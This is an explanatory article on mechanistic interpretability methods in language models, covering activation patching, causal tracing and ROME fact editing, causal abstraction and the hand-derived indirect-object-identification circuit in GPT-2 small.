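# Causal Interventions, Automatic Circuit Analysis and Feature Interpretation in Mechanistic Interpretability

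## The parts of a language model and three ways to explain what they do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so they can build a network without knowing how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast the field with behavioural testing, which records outputs for a sample of inputs and treats the network as a black box. Examining the internals can reveal differences between networks that give the same answers on a test, such as one network's use of a shortcut that fails on new inputs.

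Researchers use three main techniques to explain what the parts of a language model do. They change values inside a running network to find out which parts matter, search for the connections among those parts, and work out what individual units represent. They developed most of these methods on models much smaller than the ones people now use, and they disagree about how well the methods work on larger models. All three techniques depend on the structure of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

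### One prompt, from tokens to logits

To study how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls facts, a team at Google DeepMind gave it prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by a worked example about golf.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another.

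Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. At every position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and weights each position by how closely its key matches the query. The head then mixes the values according to those weights, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. The queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies. In the Jordan prompt, heads in the first two layers bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The model needs both names because, for most athletes, the end of the surname is not enough to identify the sport.

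Each layer also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get one number for each of its neurons (hidden units), then applies a nonlinear function to each number, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the neurons' activations. A second matrix converts them into a vector, which the MLP adds to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In Pythia, MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) take the combined name at the "Jordan" position and produce a vector that contains the athlete's sport.

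A head in layer 16 then carries the sport from "Jordan" to the last position, "of". A final matrix turns the stream at that position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. "Basketball" gets the highest probability. To measure its lead over a wrong answer such as "baseball", researchers often take the logit difference, here the score for "basketball" minus the score for "baseball". To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

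### Why the model can be drawn as a graph

Because every part adds to the stream and no part overwrites it, the stream at any depth is a sum. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The normalisation step rescales the whole vector before each part reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights.)

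The input to any head is a plain sum with one term for each earlier part, so the model can be drawn as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) makes every head and every MLP a node and draws an edge from each node to every node downstream of it. Each edge stands for one term in one sum, so a researcher can change what one head passes to another without changing what it passes to everything else.

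The standard test subject is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus the input and the output, make up the 158 nodes reported in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025). Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges. Of these, 31,320 run into attention heads, since a head's query, key and value each count as a separate input. The rest run into MLPs (1,014) and the output (157).

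Many of these possible connections may carry almost no information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the 28,512 possible links between GPT-2's heads and found that 1,051 passed its threshold for statistical significance. The typical link spanned five layers, so a diagram that joined only neighbouring layers would leave out much of the communication between heads.

Researchers choose what counts as a node. Hanna and colleagues note that individual neurons could also be nodes, but the graph would be far larger. Some researchers count a separate copy of each node at every token position, because an attention head may act differently on different words.

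### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern of values across many units, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about what the model represents.

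A circuit is a subgraph of the model that carries out a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers, built circuits out of features and the weights between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) built them out of attention heads, which are coarser units but can be used without identifying features first.

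A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Superposition, a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this when each feature is rarely active, because such features seldom interfere with one another. The evidence for large language models is still mixed.

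Of these terms, "feature" has the least settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three candidates. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that people understand, excludes properties that a network has found but people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues propose a definition that is easier to test, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and, when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it, changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

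### Which parts matter, how they connect and what they represent

Researchers use interventions to find which parts of a model matter. They replace a part's activation, or remove the information in it, and measure how much the output changes. Circuit search is used to find how the parts that matter connect, and its result is a subgraph. Feature interpretation is the study of what a neuron, a direction or a whole activation vector represents. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists measuring causal effects and discovering circuits as separate methods, though circuit discovery usually relies on measured causal effects for its evidence.

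The Jordan prompt shows why one kind of explanation is not enough. For each part of the model in turn, the Google DeepMind team replaced its activation with the one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, let only the part's direct contribution to the output change, and recorded the logit difference. Few parts had any real effect, and head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20) had the largest.

That finding alone has at least two possible explanations. L16H20 might compute Jordan's sport from the name, or it might pass on an answer that other parts have already computed. The second to sixth most important heads are also slightly less independent than the ranking suggests. When the team traced their inputs, much of their effect came from reading what L16H20 had written at the "Jordan" position. L16H20 in turn took most of its input from earlier MLPs at that position. The traced route therefore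 runs from early heads to MLPs, then to L16H20 and the output.

To find out what information travels along this route, the team combined L16H20's weights with the output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football", which gave them a simple readout of the sport. When they replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this readout, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they applied it to earlier layers at the athlete's last name token, it gave the right sport about 90% of the time by layer 6. This means the MLPs look up the sport before L16H20 passes it on.

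The team says that for much of the project they started with the readout and skipped the other steps, training a simple classifier on the residual stream. This is quicker, but a classifier that finds the sport in layer 6 shows only that the information is there, and the model might never use it. Building the readout from the weights of a head that has been shown to affect the output removes most of that doubt.

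The result covers only 1,500 athletes in three sports. The starting accuracy is 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom the model already assigned more than half its probability to the correct sport. The team concluded that MLP layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup, but made little progress on explaining how the neurons in those layers do it.

### Small models, large models and four kinds of scale

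Researchers have called models of very different sizes "small". In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. From 2022 researchers usually studied GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and is large enough to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Pythia 2.8B has more than twenty times as many parameters and would still count as small today.

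Larger models also have far larger graphs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts a separate node for each token position. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, it reports about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each. Its graph has about 128 million edges without separate positions, counted by the same method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small.

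Many current models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues cite models with as few as 8 experts in a layer and others with 256 or more. If a researcher swaps an activation in one layer, the router in a later layer may pick different experts. The measured effect then combines the activation's own role with the effect of changing experts.

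When people say that a method does or does not scale, they may mean any of four things.

One is the amount of computation required. Testing every edge separately takes at least one run of the model per edge, and each run takes more computation as the model grows. Approximations can greatly reduce this, but by themselves they don't help with the other three.

Another is the share of the computation that an explanation covers. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account that covers only attention heads leaves out most of the model, whatever its size. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A method that needs little compute and runs on a huge model may still explain very little of it.

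Interpretation can also take a lot of human effort. Olah and colleagues based their claims about image classifiers on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. Even a complete description can be too large to understand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues could fully describe what each head in a one-layer model does with a table that maps tokens to tokens, but for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries.

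The last is the complexity and length of the behaviour. The model completes both the Jordan prompt and the sentence about Mary and John with one word. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. But people mostly use language models for answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, and a circuit for one token may explain little of the answer as a whole.

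## Causal interventions on a model's internals, from 2020

The simple classifier in the Jordan study is an example of a probe. A linear probe takes the activation vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and predicts a property from it:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$ while the model stays fixed, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property can be read from the activations. Low accuracy could mean, as Barez and colleagues note, either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

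### Information that a model holds but does not use

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and has three hidden units, which hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read $x+y$ from the first unit with perfect accuracy, yet setting that unit to any other number leaves the output at 6.

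The same thing happens in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes of models trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses reached 80% to 83%.

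Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the team started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. None of these models was a transformer, but the problem doesn't depend on the architecture. A probe measures a correlation between activations and a property, and a network can carry information about that property that doesn't affect its output.

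### From drug trials to neurons

A researcher can test whether a model uses an activation by changing the activation and observing the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) took a framework for this from statistics. In the paper's medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. The paper treated GPT-2's neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the output.

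They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

To get a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead. For the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can measure these effects exactly for each prompt because they can run a language model on the same prompt under both conditions, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

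In a related test with pronouns, changing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so a well-chosen group can match the full set by leaving those heads out. The result therefore does not show that the other 134 heads do nothing.

Geiger and colleagues use the term "interchange intervention" for replacing an activation with its value from another input. Meng, Bau and colleagues named their version causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Activation patching is now the usual name for this family of methods.

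### Activation patching, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure using a pair of prompts about landmarks. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher saves its activations and records the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".
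2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the same logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that part is computed afresh.

The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that it closes:

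$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is then $(1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75$. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Repeating the patched run for every head or every MLP shows which ones matter for this pair of prompts.

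Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation saved from a late layer already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. If one part passes the answer to another, patching either may restore most of the output. The effects can therefore add up to much more than 1, so an effect of 0.75 does not mean that the part performs three quarters of the computation.

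The logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run gives "Rome" the higher score, so any patch that damages the model and makes it score both cities equally raises the logit difference from −3 to 0, which the formula counts as an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each answer's score separately.

They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Each part of the model adds a vector to the residual stream, which raises or lowers the logits by roughly fixed amounts. But the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide parts that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that one such attention head in GPT-2 small went undetected because corruption had already cut the right answer's probability to 3%, leaving almost no room for a further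 fall.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching detects only the parts of the model that respond differently to the two prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian translation to find where it represents the language. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three when they changed the repeated name, but they found all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

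Researchers now often use several kinds of corrupted prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, used one set of prompts that changed the symbol of the correct option and another that changed its content.

### Restoring, destroying and ablating

The procedure above restores information by putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether a part of the model is sufficient to bring back the right answer. A researcher can also destroy information by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the part is necessary for the right answer.

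Heimersheim and Nanda show that destroying activations and restoring them can give different results, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Destroying the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so this method finds both. In a run on the corrupted prompt, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored activations would therefore miss the head.

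The pattern reverses when either of two parts is enough by itself. Destroying one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring either brings the answer back. Such redundancy occurs in real models such as GPT-2 small, where some heads partly take over when another is ablated.

Ablation also destroys information, and researchers use three main replacement values:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It needs no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning inside a model, and the part may never output it in normal use.
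- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average activation over a dataset. This keeps whatever is common to all the inputs and removes what is particular to one.
- **Resampling ablation** uses the part's activation on another input, so the replacement is a value that the part really produces. Destroying information with a corrupted prompt is one form of this.

By default, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses a corrupted example to destroy information. It offers zero ablation when there is no suitable pair of examples, but warns that the zeros take the model outside its normal range. Any change in the output may then come from the missing information or from the unusual input to later layers.

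Zero ablation is also less specific than patching. A head's activation may reflect the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and zeroing it removes all three. Patching in the activation from a well-chosen second prompt can change only one of them.

### Direct effects and path patching

Patching an activation normally affects every later part of the model. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and a later head B reads from A. Ordinary patching cannot show whether A influences the output only through B, or whether A writes the answer directly and B merely strengthens or weakens it.

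Path patching changes what A sends to one chosen receiver. The receiver's input is a sum, so the researcher can swap a single term. Leaving out normalisation, the receiver's new input is

$$h' = h - a + a'$$

where $a$ is A's output in the current run and $a'$ is its output in the other run. Every other part still receives $a$. If the receiver is the final output, the result is A's direct effect. The Google DeepMind team measured this when it ranked the heads in the Jordan study.

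Path patching gives more detail but takes more computation, because a model has far more edges than nodes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole layers of the residual stream, moving on to individual heads and MLPs, and saving path patching for the connections between parts that have proved important. Gradient-based estimates make it feasible to screen far more connections.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

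Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a model recalls facts. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. The noise was three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

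They then restored one residual stream vector at a time. As expected, restoring late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, because the model is about to give its answer there. Restoring middle-layer vectors at the last token of the subject, in this case the end of "Space Needle", also had a strong effect. At layer 15, this raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

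They restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single MLP usually did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, this gained up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

In a further test, the researchers restored an early residual stream vector but kept the later MLPs at that token fixed to their corrupted outputs. The early layers then lost their effect, but they did not when attention was held fixed instead. This is good evidence that the early layers influence the answer through the MLPs.

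Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first layers mattered more in those models. Some individual facts were exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word that mattered was "Mitsubishi", not the subject's last word.

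Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with different methods. When they swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the middle layers mostly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways beyond removing the subject, but they don't claim that the original peak is an illusion.

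They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts about two people, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention on average. When the names are swapped, the heads behave normally and attend to the new answer, but when noise is added instead, they divide their attention almost evenly between the two people.

Restoring several layers together also sharpened the result. With noise, the peak effect for a group of layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The traces are therefore evidence that a range of middle layers works together, but they provide little evidence about any single layer. The Jordan study, which did not use noise, supports the same broad picture because it also found that MLPs look up the sport at the athlete's last name token.

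### Where tracing locates a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that converts keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a new answer. The edited matrix is

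$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to keep other memories intact. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

In GPT-2 XL, they tried to insert 7,500 false facts. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one for essentially every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, which the team took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

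Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact has a strong trace. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers.

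They also measured how much of the variation in editing success the choice of layer and the tracing result could explain. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

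Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows which weights can be changed to alter the model's answer. A strong enough change in one layer may override what several others contribute, and Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. But the dispute does weaken their use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored, because if edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little information about the fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

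It is also unclear how much an edit changes a model's knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLP weights hold patterns of word use. In their view, a model edited to name Rome as Canada's capital should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and an edit about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". ROME's edits did poorly on both tests. Meng and colleagues had already reported that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately, so the failure in reverse is unsurprising. The failure with synonyms is harder to reconcile with the idea that ROME rewrites a fact.

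### Testing a whole hypothesis

Patching one part at a time produces a list of important parts. Testing an explanation of what those parts compute together requires predicting what the model will output when its internals change. Causal abstraction provides these predictions by comparing the network with a simple algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network follows an algorithm that first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$, and that it stores $x+y$ at some location. Suppose the network processes (1, 2, 3), but the researcher replaces the activation at that location with its value from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $4+5+3 = 12$. The location plays the role of $x+y$ if the network and the algorithm agree after this replacement for every pair of inputs.

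This is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes, because the network has to give a specific new answer. It also avoids the problem with probes. In the hand-built network described earlier, the probe reads $x+y$ perfectly from a hidden unit, but swapping that unit's value leaves the output at 6 instead of changing it to 12.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, which they had trained on a difficult set of logic problems in English. Each problem gives two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and asks how they are related. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy, while an older kind of network reached 46.3%. The researchers hypothesised that BERT first works out how matching phrases are related and then combines the results. For each kind of phrase, they took 1,000 problems that BERT had solved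 and swapped activations between every pair.

No location passed for every pair of problems, so the researchers looked for the largest group of problems within which every swap gave the predicted answer. BERT had a sizeable group for almost all kinds of phrase, and the older network's groups were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that the model used it at only a few.

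The result supports a partial match between BERT and the algorithm. The researchers selected each group because the swaps worked within it, so the match might not extend to new problems. They also tested the phrases separately, which leaves open whether BERT follows the complete algorithm on any one problem.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a model's internals. The researcher swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap is harmless, and then checks whether the model still behaves as before. The researcher also replaces information that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant inside the parts it treats as important.

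In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the head's output should depend only on the word "Nobel", so the researcher can take it from a prompt in which "Nobel" is followed by a random word. The neuron's other input should depend only on "Peace", so it can come from a prompt with a random first word. If the model still answers "Prize", the explanation passes the test. If the head also carried information about the second word, the model would probably give a worse answer.

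A good score alone is not enough, because a hypothesis that treats every part of the model as important allows no swaps and passes automatically. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing performance against size, and consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the parts more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They also warn that an incomplete explanation can seem complete if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

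### Patching a direction instead of a whole part

If features are directions in activation space, replacing a head's or MLP's whole output changes many features at once. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction, or a subspace spanned by several, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They often use optimisation to find the direction whose patch has the largest effect.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that patching activations along a direction can produce an illusion. The misleading direction combines two others, one of which varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies with the property in normal use but would affect the output if pushed to an unusual value.

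Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let the first be the disconnected direction and the second the dormant one, and let the output depend only on the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so the model's output is the same for both. Now patch the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from A into B:

$$B + (u \cdot A - u \cdot B)\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the model uses the property through the diagonal direction, although the model doesn't use the property here. Replacing the whole activation reveals the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. The same illusion can occur in larger subspaces, since adding directions that barely vary makes little difference.

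Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept. For example, if prompt A instead gives (1, 1) and prompt B gives (−1, −1), the diagonal patch turns B into exactly A, and the second number takes a value that it has in normal use. The diagonal still includes a direction with no effect on the output, but that does no harm. The first case was a problem because the patch activated something that normally stays at zero. Comparing the patch with a replacement of the whole activation, and checking whether the patch creates unusual values, can help to distinguish the two cases.

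### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If researchers have too much freedom in choosing this mapping, it can itself perform the computation they hope to find in the network.

In the adding network, for example, a researcher can describe the raw inputs by the numbers $s = x+y$, $y$ and $z$. For (1, 2, 3), these are 3, 2 and 3. Replacing $s$ with its value from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and converting back to the original inputs gives $x = 9-2 = 7$, $y = 2$ and $z = 3$. The network adds these and outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The test has therefore located $x+y$ in the raw inputs, where the network has not yet added anything, because the researcher's mapping did the addition.

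This example needs only a linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues (2025) extended the objection to arbitrary non-linear mappings. These can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, so a perfect score reveals very little about how the network works.

One reply is to restrict the mapping. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues assigned a separate group of neurons to each variable, which rules out the trick above. Later methods that search over directions allow more freedom, because a model may spread a variable over many neurons. Any restriction assumes something about how networks represent information, and swapping activations cannot by itself show that the assumption is true. A useful control is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If the algorithm matches that network equally well, the match is no evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm.

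## A circuit worked out by hand in GPT-2 small, 2022

Wang and colleagues used patching to work out by hand a circuit for one behaviour of GPT-2 small. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. The team claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule, and sorted them into seven classes. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56.

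### From the answer back to the repeated name

The team worked backwards from the output with path patching. They made a second version of each test sentence with three unrelated names, so the grammar stayed the same but no name appeared twice. They took the replacement values from these second versions, so a large fall in the logit difference means that a head sends the chosen receiver information the model needs for the task. They counted routes through MLPs as direct, so the circuit contains only attention heads and treats the MLPs as part of the connections between them.

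With the output as the receiver, three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had large positive effects. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) At the last word, "to", these heads attend mainly to the right name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights and then through the model's output matrix. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

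Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. The team speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident and so reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

The team next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". A head's query determines where it reads from, so the team patched what each earlier head contributes to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 mattered, and patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team called these four S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, John.

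These heads could mark John by name or by position. To separate the two, the team patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names at the start moves the first "John" but leaves John as the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the positions but changes the names. The results roughly fit a sum:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When the team reversed both, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

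The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so earlier heads must already have recorded there that the name is a repeat. Patching the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the team called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, a type that researchers already knew from other models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, so these two attend from the second "John" to the "and" that follows the first. They rely on previous token heads, which record at "and" that the word before it was "John". Patching the induction heads' keys at "and" identified two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

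To confirm that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position information, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that reduction.

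The classes below are in the order of the model's computation. They include three heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which the team found through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
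| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "and" and write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
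| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate as a group when the name movers are missing |

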